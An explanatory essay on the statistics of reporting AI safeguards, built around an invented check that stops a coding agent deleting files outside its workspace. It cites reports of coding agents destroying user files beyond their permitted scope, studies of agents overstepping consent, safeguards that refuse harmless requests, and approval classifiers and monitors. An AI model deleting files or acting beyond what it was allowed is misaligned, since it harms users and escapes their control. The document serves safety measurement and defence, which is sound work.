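# Reporting an AI safeguard whose cost is measured and whose benefit is not

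## Why a safeguard's cost is known before its benefit

A safeguard is any measure that developers add to an AI system, or to its surroundings, to prevent a failure or limit its harm. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers and a rule that a program must get a person's approval before it spends money. A safeguard's cost includes money, time, and the legitimate work it stops by mistake. If the failure is common, a test of modest size measures both this cost and the harm prevented. If the failure happens once in several hundred runs, the same test gives a good estimate of the cost but very little information about the harm prevented, and the developers still have to decide what to publish.

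The following example and its figures are invented. A team runs a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads files, writes code and executes commands on a user's computer. The user assigns it a workspace, a folder where it may change anything. The agent sometimes deletes files outside that folder, so the team adds a check that runs before each deletion and blocks it if the target is outside the workspace. The team then gives the agent the same 1,000 tasks twice, once without the check and once with it.

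| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks with a deletion outside the workspace | 2 | 0 |
| Mean tokens per task | 40,000 | 42,400 |

Model providers bill by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At $10 per million tokens, the average task costs 40 cents without the check and 42.4 cents with it, a rise of 6%. The difference between a task's two runs varies widely, because the agent seldom takes the same steps twice on a task. The mean difference is 2,400 tokens, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is 12,000. The run with the check probably cost less in many tasks.

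Real coding agents have deleted the wrong files. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions by its GPT-5.6 model, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its Codex coding agent (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often the model had tried to redefine HOME, the setting that records where a user's own files are, to make a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, a check much like the invented team's.

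### Cost, benefit and failure rate

The cost of the check includes extra tokens, delay, staff time and any tasks that the agent no longer completes. The extra tokens are the easiest to count. The cost also includes false blocks, which are legitimate actions that the safeguard stops. For example, a user may ask the agent to clear out an old folder elsewhere on the disk, and the check blocks the deletion.

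A miss is the opposite error, a harmful action that the safeguard lets through. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an accident that a safeguard could miss. A developer told an agent, Claude Code, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. When the agent cleaned them out, it followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. A check that only tested whether each folder's written path was inside the workspace would probably have allowed the deletion.

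The benefit is the reduction in failures, or in their harm, that the safeguard causes. The team saw failures fall from two to none, but it does not yet know how much of that fall the check caused.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs in which a failure could have occurred. In the example, the agent was able to delete outside files in every task, so the rate without the check is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. If it had been able to do so in only 400 tasks, the same two failures would make the rate 0.5%. "A handful of reports" can't be turned into a rate because it has no denominator. Neither can OpenAI's assurance, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, that such deletions are extremely rare. They may well be, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

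The choice of tasks matters just as much. In the purpose-built tests of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, about a hundred times the invented team's rate for a related kind of failure. Each rate describes coding agents on one set of tasks, and applying it to another set requires some argument that the two sets are similar.

### A thousand observations against two

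The team can measure the safeguard's added token use on every task by subtracting the token count of the run without it from that of the run with it. The 1,000 differences vary widely, but their average varies much less, and its 95% interval runs from about 1,660 to 3,140 tokens per task. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This interval is narrow enough to use for budgeting.

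The benefit is harder to measure, because the check can only prevent a deletion that the agent would otherwise have made. If the agent attempts no such deletion, a perfect check and a broken one that never fires produce the same number of failures. The team learns from the 998 uneventful tasks that failures are rare, which limits how much any safeguard could have prevented, but not whether this safeguard works.

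The two remaining tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so it might well leave the outside files alone if the team repeated the tasks without any check. The clean second runs could be due to the check or to luck. If the check did nothing, both failures would still be on the same side of the comparison half the time, just as two coin flips match half the time.

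A smaller test would have widened the gap between what the team knew about the check's cost and what it knew about the benefit. With 200 tasks, the team would still have learned roughly how many extra tokens the check uses. But at a failure rate of 0.2%, it would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures in the runs without the check, and so no way to measure an improvement.

Published tests of real systems show the same imbalance, because routine cases are much easier to collect than dangerous ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a system that protects a user's files from an agent, and 112 routine tasks were enough to compare its success rate and its demands on the user with a baseline. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks an agent's commands in place of the user. The company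 measured false blocks on 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff but had only 52 commands for measuring misses on real behaviour, since each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex and ran into the same shortage. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) measured usability on real internal traffic, where the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. For safety, they used datasets with synthetic cases, because real traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic commands that went beyond what the user wanted. That rate measures how the reviewer responds to dangerous commands, but not how often they appear in ordinary work.

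The other option is to run a very large number of tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare how often two of its models were flagged for serious misbehaviour. Few teams that add a check to a coding agent can run a simulation that large.

The benefit is hard to measure here because the failure is rare. When failures are common enough, an ordinary test can measure a safeguard's benefit easily. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmless tasks that they can complete without leaving their permitted scope. When the experimenters removed from the prompt a declaration of what the user had consented to, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on paired scenarios. If the declaration made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur in about one in 4,000 experiments. Rare costs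 are as hard to detect as rare failures. If the invented check ruined an important overnight job once in 2,000 tasks, the team's test would quite likely have missed it, and the reported figure of 2,400 tokens would leave out the check's largest cost.

### Four statements that reports confuse

A team with results like these may write "it works", "it does not work", "we could not tell" or "we did not test". These claims mean different things, and authors switch between them without noticing.

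The drop from two failures to none does not establish that the safeguard works, even though it is a 100% reduction. Reports of real incidents can be overread in the same way. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) observes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox (a barrier that confines the agent to permitted files) or its approval prompts, and concludes that the incidents "prove" the need for a sandbox. Sandboxes probably do help, since they limit which files the agent can delete. But the count of reports does not prove it, because nobody has published how many runs took place with the sandbox and how many without. The people who give an agent long, risky jobs may also be the ones who switch the sandbox off.

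Medicine has more experience with the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a treatment does not work when the study could not tell. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial enrolled 100, which gave it a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference that doctors cared about was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticised a study for the same mistake. It had concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, although its confidence interval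 included an 18-point reduction in risk.

The claim "it does not work" requires strong evidence. Burton, in a blog for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, reserves it for cases where a large body of evidence, with large numbers of patients, shows no detectable difference, so any remaining effect must be trivially small. The invented team has far too little evidence to make that claim, and would still have too little if it had counted two failures in each column.

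An untested benefit can be mistaken for a tested one, because a test can take place and still give no information. Suppose that the team had picked 1,000 tasks in which the agent had no permission to delete files. The table would show no failures with or without the check, and a reader would take this for a real comparison that found no difference. Altman and Bland recommend that anyone who hears "there is no evidence" first ask whether there is any information at all. A team that has not tested the benefit needs to start testing, but if it has run a test that could not tell, it needs a larger or more sensitive one.

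The team in this invented example could not tell from its actual results whether the check helped. The counts favour the check, but they rest on only two events. The benefit is unverified, meaning that the evidence so far neither establishes it nor rules it out.

### Withholding a claim and withholding data

The team might therefore decide not to claim that its check prevents deletions. But caution about that claim is no reason to leave out the counts of two failures and zero.

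Inconclusive counts can be useful later, when someone pools them with counts from other studies. Altman and Bland's 1995 note also discusses drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. An overview of 24 trials found that the treatment cut deaths by 22%, though only five of the trials had shown a statistically significant effect on their own. The overview also needed the numbers from the other 19. If several teams test similar checks and each sees only a handful of failures, their pooled results might settle whether the checks help when no single team's results can, but only if every team publishes.

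AI developers sometimes publish figures without drawing firm conclusions from them. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures whether a monitoring model can tell, from the tested model's written reasoning alone, when that model has promised background work it cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made such promises so rarely that each data point rested on 2 to 5 cases. The score was lower than the previous model's, but OpenAI called the apparent decline "highly uncertain" and warned that error bars on points like these can be misleadingly small. The shortage of cases was good news about the model's behaviour, and it will recur wherever developers make a failure rarer.

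Publishing the data without a claim is also risky, because many readers will take a bare "2 against 0" as proof that the check works. The hypothetical team also has users who must decide now whether to switch the check on, and who would like more than a table to go on. The team can tell them what the check costs, but its case for the benefit consists of two failures without the check, none with it, and a plausible idea of why it would help. The team has to work out what it may publish on that basis.

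## Measuring and reporting the cost

The hypothetical team has one good figure for its check: it adds 2,400 tokens per task. A user deciding whether to switch the check on will also want to know how often it will interfere with their work, how much delay it will add, and whether the agent will still finish the task. Each of these drawbacks needs its own denominator, and they don't all affect the same people.

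| Cost | How to count it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | Legitimate actions stopped, per legitimate action attempted | The user whose work stops |
| Tokens | Extra tokens per task | Whoever pays the model provider |
| Delay | Extra seconds per action and per task, at the median and in the slowest 5% of cases | Anyone waiting for the agent |
| Task success | Tasks lost, per task attempted | The user |
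| Answer quality | How often a judge prefers the answer given without the safeguard, per request answered | The user, who may not notice |
| Staff time | Hours to build the safeguard, then hours per month to maintain it | The developer |
| Paused work | Number of people held up, times weeks | The developer, and customers waiting for the product |

The false-block rate should be the share of harmless prompts that were blocked, with attacks left out of the total. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, zihaoliu's blog post on tests from March 2026, compared two guardrail libraries, which are ready-made packages of checks for chatbots. Half of the 500 prompts were attacks. One library, Guardrails AI, blocked six of the harmless prompts, or 2.5%. Dividing by all 500 prompts would have given 1.2%, a lower rate only because the test contained so many attacks. Even the 2.5% rate doesn't carry over to ordinary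 use, because zihaoliu chose harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process.

A false-block rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per task. Anthropic counted Claude Code's false blocks per command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports them per task for Caper, a system that tries out each of a coding agent's commands in a sealed copy of the workspace before approving it. Caper blocked the necessary command at least once in 1.0% of 102 safe tasks. The per-task rate matters more to a user who leaves the agent running overnight, and it is much higher than the per-action rate when tasks take many actions. If a check wrongly stops one legitimate action in 500, and a task takes 40 such actions, about 8% of tasks will hit at least one false block, assuming the blocks are independent.

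Tests seldom capture staff time and paused work, which occur before the test or outside it. Suppose ten engineers stop work on a release for two weeks to build the check. That takes up to 20 person-weeks from other work, and less if some of them still do other useful work during that time. The team should publish the number of weeks, the number of people and what work stopped. A per-task figure is misleading unless the number of tasks is known, because 20 person-weeks is trivial over ten million tasks and large over a thousand. The person-weeks also leave out the effect on customers who waited two more weeks for the release.

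### Running the same tasks twice

The interval around the 2,400 tokens takes two lines of arithmetic. Dividing the standard deviation of the paired differences by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error, which is the typical error in the average:

standard error = 12,000 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 379 tokens

95% interval = 2,400 ± 1.96 × 379 ≈ 1,656 to 3,144 tokens

This is a rise of 4.1% to 7.9% over the 40,000 tokens that an average task uses without the check. A customer who runs 100,000 tasks a month at $10 per million tokens can expect to pay about $2,400 more a month, and could reasonably budget for $1,656 to $3,144. The calculation assumes that the measured tasks are independent and resemble the customer's own.

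Running each task both with and without the check makes the estimate much more precise, because the large differences between tasks cancel out and only the variation between two runs of the same task remains. Some coding tasks use ten times as many tokens as others, so token use across tasks might have a standard deviation of 30,000. In that case, if the team had used the same number of runs but given the agent 1,000 tasks without the check and a different 1,000 with it, the standard error would have been about 1,340 tokens. The interval would have run from roughly −230 to 5,030, leaving open whether the check used any extra tokens at all. To match the paired result, the team would have needed about 12,500 tasks on each side.

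Pairing does not protect against changes over time. If the team did all the runs without the check on Monday and all the runs with it on Thursday, an update by the model provider on Wednesday could affect the difference between them. Alternating the two kinds of run solves most of this problem.

The team can look for any remaining noise by running the unchanged system again and comparing the two runs. The difference between them is the noise floor. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for language models built from many subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Operators can speed these models up by running even fewer experts, but this makes some models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The SafeStart safeguard runs the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens,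 then switches to the reduced number.

The researchers used the same prompts for every version of a model and had it always choose its most likely next token, which in principle gives the same answer each time. They then reran the original models four times with the prompts in a different order. On one of them, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 17 of 472 answers went from safe to harmful between two runs and 19 went the other way, because chips that process many requests together don't do the arithmetic identically each time. These flips mostly cancelled out, and over 84 such comparisons on seven models, the share of harmful answers never shifted by more than 2.75 percentage points. A measured change of two points on these prompts would therefore mean very little, but the 18.4-point rise on one model after the researchers cut the experts was clearly real.

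For the invented team, a rerun without the check should give an average difference within about 740 tokens of zero. If the difference were 1,500 tokens, something other than the check would be changing the token count, and the interval above would be too narrow.

### How costs come out too low

Computer security has had this problem for longer than AI has. Defences against software attacks nearly always slow a program down, and researchers are under some pressure to keep the slowdown below an accepted figure such as 5%. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) examined 50 papers proposing such defences, from four leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015. Two readers independently checked each paper for 22 kinds of error. The papers had five errors on average, and only one had none. The papers from 2015 were no better than those from 2010.

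The most common error, found in 80% of the papers, was not reporting how much the measurements varied. The second most common, found in 69% of the papers where it could arise, was reporting an overall slowdown from only part of a standard set of tests without justifying the choice. The reported slowdown is then too low if the omitted tests are the ones that slow down most. Nearly half of the papers measured only running time and ignored other overheads such as memory use. Some papers also made arithmetic errors. A program that goes from 5 seconds to 20 has slowed down by 300%, but dividing the increase by the new time instead of the old one gives 75%.

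A subtler error is to time a defence on a mostly idle machine. A server using 10% of its processor can do a lot of extra work and still answer just as many requests per second, so the defence doesn't seem to slow the server down until it gets busy. The invented team could make the same mistake by timing its check on an idle computer. van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and thought inattention caused most of the errors. Their sample is old and contains no language models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to AI safeguards, but the errors aren't specific to the software of 2015.

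An early version of SafeStart had a fault that did not affect any of the sizes its developers timed, which were 1, 8, 32, 128 and 256 simultaneous requests. With 3, 5, 6 or 12 requests on one model, that version kept only 54% to 72% of the speed gained by cutting experts, while the corrected version kept 91% to 95%. The developers found the fault, fixed it and published both sets of figures. Anyone who tests only at powers of two could miss a similar fault.

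Reporting only the median can also hide long delays. Wu and colleagues timed Caper's approver, the model that decides on each command, with and without a report of what the command had done in the sealed copy. The median delay was almost the same, at 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without. But one decision in twenty took longer than 6.4 seconds with the report, and longer than 11.4 without it. Users remember long waits, so a developer who compared only medians would have missed the difference that mattered most to them. Both versions also make the user wait about three seconds longer per command than with no approver. Over a task with 20 commands, this adds a minute or more, including the half-second that the sealed copy adds to each allowed command.

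The hardest cost to see is a less helpful answer, because a chatbot that answers a harmless question but leaves out the useful part doesn't raise the refusal rate. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tries to measure this loss in six languages. It compares four safety-trained models with copies whose weights were edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound risky, and another language model judged which answer was more helpful. The paper defines the cost of safety training as the share of questions on which the judge preferred the edited copy.

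The safeguard generally reduced helpfulness more in the other five languages than in English. On the hardest of the three question sets, extra refusals explained most of this difference. On the other two, refusal rates were nearly the same as in English in most settings, but the gap in helpfulness remained. When both versions answered, the judge's reasons mostly concerned how usable and complete the answer was. A developer who counted only refusals would have concluded that the safeguard affected speakers of Thai or Korean about as much as speakers of English.

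The edited copy is only a stand-in for a model that never had safety training, and the share of wins does not measure the size of the loss, because two equally good models would each win some of the comparisons. The gap between languages is more informative. A low cost can also mean that a safeguard is barely working. The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in several languages, but Yoon and colleagues attribute this to its safety training hardly taking effect there. Similarly, the invented check would cost very little if a bug kept it from ever running.

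### When "no significant slowdown" means very little

The second library in zihaoliu's test, NeMo Guardrails, calls a language model three times per request, while a plain chatbot calls one once. It added 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, to the median response time. The p-value was 0.13 after correcting for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and by convention a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. zihaoliu reported that the slowdown was not significant and then treated it as negligible.

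Altman and Bland described this mistake in medicine, and here it is made about a delay. The best estimate is still a slowdown of almost half a second. The post gives no interval, but treating the p-value as though it came from a simple test of an average gives a rough one, from about 130 milliseconds faster to about 1,000 milliseconds slower. The result is therefore consistent both with a safeguard that adds no delay and with one that adds a full second to each response.

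There are other reasons to think the delay is real. On harmless requests, which make up nearly all ordinary traffic, the library added 600 to 960 milliseconds. On direct attacks it was slightly faster than the plain chatbot, because it stopped them before the main model began to answer. Half of the test set was attacks, so the overall result mixes the two effects. The statistical test also treated the two sets of times as unrelated samples, although each configuration seems to have received the same prompts. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive. Finally, zihaoliu sent requests one at a time, 40 seconds apart, and points out that a busy service would probably see longer delays. Token use rose by 65%, from 656 to 1,084 per request, which was much easier to detect.

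To claim that a safeguard's cost is small, a team has to show that a large cost is unlikely. The usual method comes from drug trials. Before the test, the team chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest cost it would accept. Afterward, it can call the cost acceptably small only if even the worst end of the 95% interval is within the margin, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. NeMo Guardrails would fail with a margin of 300 milliseconds. It would also fail with a margin of 500, even though the estimate is 443, because the interval extends to about 1,000.

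The invented team needs this method for task success. Suppose that the agent completed 810 of the 1,000 tasks without the check and 802 with it. It completed 50 tasks only without the check and 42 only with it, for a net loss of 8. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the team could not conclude that the check has no effect on task success, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.1. If the team had set a margin of 3 points in advance, it could claim that the check passed. With a margin of 2 points, it would need about 2,500 tasks at the same rates to make that claim.

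SafeStart's developers used a margin of 3 points for the rise in harmful answers that remained with their safeguard in place. In a final test on 889 new requests, the rise was 0.6 points on one model, 0.8 on another and 2.6 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first two passed, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because the uncertainty around its estimate extended beyond the margin. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reported the failure and admitted that they had settled on the margin too late, after running the first two models in the main study. A much tighter margin would have been hard to use, because rerunning an unchanged model could shift the result by up to 2.75 points.

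The margin also depends on who chooses it. A developer who pays for the tokens may find a one-second delay acceptable, while a user who waits through it two hundred times a day may not. Readers will need their own margin when they weigh the cost against whatever the safeguard might prevent, and publishing the interval lets them apply one.

### Two costs measured in live use

Google's work on C++, a programming language that much of its software uses, is a good example of measuring a safeguard's cost in the systems that run it. Programs in C++ can read or write past the end of a block of memory, and attackers exploit this. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes adding automatic checks against it across Google's production services, including Search and Gmail. The average "performance impact" was 0.30%. It had been 0.35% until engineers found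 and removed an unnecessary check, so careful measurement also helped reduce the cost.

The post also describes work that the percentage doesn't capture. Google turned the checks on in its tests more than a year earlier, fixed hundreds of bugs that they exposed, and then extended them to production over several months. Google also acknowledges that a third of a percent, at its scale, took a substantial amount of computing. The post gives no uncertainty interval and does not explain whether "performance" means processor time or delay. A few components still run without the checks, and a handful of speed-critical sections of code bypass them. If those are the places where the checks would have been slowest, the average slightly understates the checks' full effect on performance.

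Anthropic's classifiers screen users' questions and the chatbot's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made the product nearly useless. A revised version aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals. It also increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by an estimated 23.7%, based on token prices and efficient software. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports both figures and acknowledges that the extra computing makes the models more expensive to use and that the refusals frustrate people with harmless questions. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates what a chemistry student would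 experience.

The 2026 version needs much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check that uses very little computation because it reads signals the chatbot already produces while it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second check that uses more. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The earlier 0.38% measured something slightly different, the rise in refusals over an unguarded model. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, so the rate of false blocks could be lower than 0.05%.

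The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold cut in computing compared with an experimental classifier, which used about 50% more than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the cut is closer to 27-fold. That is still very large, but a customer would rather know how much computing the new system adds. If the previous generation still added 23.7%, the new system would add a little under 1%. This is only a rough guess, because Anthropic changed both the chatbot and parts of the older classifier system between the two papers.

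## What the sample could have shown about the benefit

The invented team saw no deletions outside the workspace in the 1,000 tasks it ran with the check. A perfect check would produce that result, but so might one that occasionally lets a deletion through. The team can calculate how high the failure rate could be.

Suppose the true failure rate with the check is p. If the tasks are independent, the agent gets through all n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

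(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. For 1,000 tasks, the upper bound is 0.30%. The team's failure rate without the check was 0.2%, which is below this bound, so a run with no failures doesn't rule out that the check made deletions more common. If the true rate stayed at 0.2% with the check, the team would have had a 13.5% chance of seeing no failures.

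Surgeons have also reported zeros like this. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* in response to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The paper advises taking 3/n as the maximum risk whenever a series of more than 30 patients has no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can therefore claim only that the complication rate is below 3%, not that it is zero.

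The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often public test suites would miss a rare harm. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite will show no harm 73.1% of the time, and the 520 prompts in AdvBench will show none 59.4% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing the harm to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites in the review contains. If the harm occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. The harm rates are assumed, since few developers publish measured ones.

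The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two of the suites with 9,089 requests from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. A clean result on such a suite does not bound the failure rate in ordinary use unless there is an argument connecting the suite to ordinary use.

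Watching for several kinds of failure at once raises the bound. Suppose the invented team also looked for leaked passwords, overwritten settings and other accidents, ten kinds in all, and saw none of them. The 0.30% bound holds for any one kind chosen in advance, but the chance that at least one of ten such bounds is wrong is higher. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple correction for M kinds of failure, which replaces the 3 with the natural logarithm of M ÷ 0.05. For ten kinds, that is 5.3, so the bound rises to 0.53%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues consider this correction conservative and derive tighter bounds.

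### Two failures against none

The benefit is the difference between two columns of the team's table, and an upper bound describes only one of them. Medical researchers call each side of such a comparison an arm.

The team can't reuse the formula behind its interval for the tokens, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the arm with no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the team were certain. For the other arm, it gives −0.08% to 0.48%, although a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually too narrow for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly redraws samples from the observed results, also did badly in the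 paper's simulations. If the results contain no failures, neither will any redrawn sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. Its accompanying software, evalstats, won't calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Although the invented team has 1,000 tasks per arm, it has only two failures, so the formula breaks down for the same reason as in a small test. An exact interval, which is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count, avoids the problem. The exact 95% intervals are 0.02% to 0.72% without the check and 0% to 0.37% with it. (The second upper limit is higher than 0.30% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one because exact intervals tend to be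 slightly too wide, but the choice makes little difference for these counts.

The intervals overlap heavily, but that alone doesn't settle whether the rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the arms directly by fixing the total at two failures and calculating how they would divide between the arms if the check did nothing. Each failure would be about equally likely to fall in either arm, so both would fall in the same arm about half the time, which gives a p-value of about 0.50.

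Strictly, the team should use a paired test, because it ran the same tasks in both arms. McNemar's test, the usual choice, counts only tasks where one run failed and the other didn't. There are two of those, so the p-value is again 0.50. Pairing made the token estimate much more precise, but it adds little precision to the estimate for rare failures unless the agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time.

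If no failures occur with the check, the team needs six without it to get a p-value below 0.05, the equivalent of six coin tosses that all land the same way. Five failures against none gives 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.063, and six against none gives 0.031. If one failure occurs with the check, the team needs eight without it, and if two occur, it needs ten. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* criticises researchers who conclude that a sample was too small simply because one arm had no events. No events in the treated arm and a moderate number in the other is clear evidence of protection.

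Both failures fell in the arm without the check, which is weak evidence that the check works. Given two failures, this result was certain if the check is perfect, had a 4 in 9 chance if it halves failures, and had a 1 in 4 chance if it does nothing. The result was therefore four times as likely with a perfect check as with a useless one, but only 1.8 times as likely with a check that halves failures as with a useless one. Someone who already had good reason to trust the check could reasonably become a little more confident in it, while a sceptic would hardly change their mind.

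For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison, since Fisher's test is often too cautious. The comparison starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the counts. Their default prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. On the team's data, it gives a probability of about 87.5% that the check lowers the failure rate. Fisher's test corresponds to the prior least favourable to the check, which gives 75%. Neither prior is very sensible here, because nobody thought it plausible that the agent would delete outside files in half of its tasks. With so few failures, the probability depends heavily on the prior. Even under the default prior, the 95% interval for the check's effect runs from 6.5 fewer failures per 1,000 tasks to 1.6 more.

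### How many tasks the team would need

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the invented check is perfect and the true failure rate without it is 0.2%. To detect a benefit, the team needs at least six failures in the arm without the check, but it should expect only two. The probability of six or more is 1.7%, so the test had only 1.7% power to detect even a perfect check. The trial of treatments for bleeding veins that Altman and Bland criticised had 5% power.

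With 4,000 tasks per arm, the team should expect eight failures without the check and would see at least six about 81% of the time. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, so about 4,000 tasks per arm would be enough to detect a perfect check.

A check that only halves the failure rate is much harder to detect, because failures occur in both arms and the counts vary in both. The usual formula for 80% power is

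tasks per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate without the check and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the calculation is

7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500 tasks per arm

At that size, the team should expect 47 failures without the check and about 23 with it. Fisher's test is a little stricter than the test the formula assumes, so it would need about 25,500 tasks per arm.

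| Tasks per arm | Failures expected without the check | Power if the check is perfect | Power if it halves failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 21% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 81% | 13% |
| 25,500 | 51 | Over 99% | 80% |

The second row shows that the team would gain little by doubling its test. The number of failures matters more than the number of tasks. If the agent failed in 2% of tasks and the check halved that rate, about 2,300 tasks per arm would be enough. This is why some researchers deliberately make failures more common.

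Comparing harm rates between two arms takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the rate in one. Kaur's 299 prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% when no harm appears, but detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per arm. Kaur estimated that the eight suites' power to detect that fall ranged from 14.9% for the suite with 250 prompts to 59.3% for the one with 2,100, so none reached 80%. A developer who runs one of these suites before and after adding a safeguard and finds no significant change has probably learned little about whether the safeguard works.

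### Why a significant result would exaggerate the benefit

The 1,000-task test could still produce a significant result by luck, but the team shouldn't trust the size of the effect it measures. Suppose the check halves the failure rate from 2 per 1,000 tasks to 1, preventing one failure per 1,000 tasks. A significant result requires at least six failures without the check and none with it, or a wider gap if any occur with it. Every significant result would therefore overstate the effect at least sixfold.

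Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and its factor the exaggeration ratio. They call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a check that truly halves failures, with 1,000 tasks per arm. Only six or seven teams will find a significant benefit, and each will report that its check prevents at least six failures per 1,000 tasks. If the other teams don't publish, readers will see a few seemingly consistent results that make the effect look six times too large. The exaggeration looks milder in percentages, because a team with six failures without the check and none with it would report a 100% reduction, only twice the true 50%. Type S errors are less of a worry in this example, since only about one in 80 significant results would make the check look harmful.

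The exaggeration ratio depends on an assumption about the true effect. If the check were perfect, it would prevent two failures per 1,000 tasks, and a significant result would overstate that effect at least threefold. Gelman and Carlin consider the hardest part of the calculation to be finding a plausible effect size from information outside the study. The invented team might get this information by reading old transcripts and judging how many of the deletions the check would have stopped.

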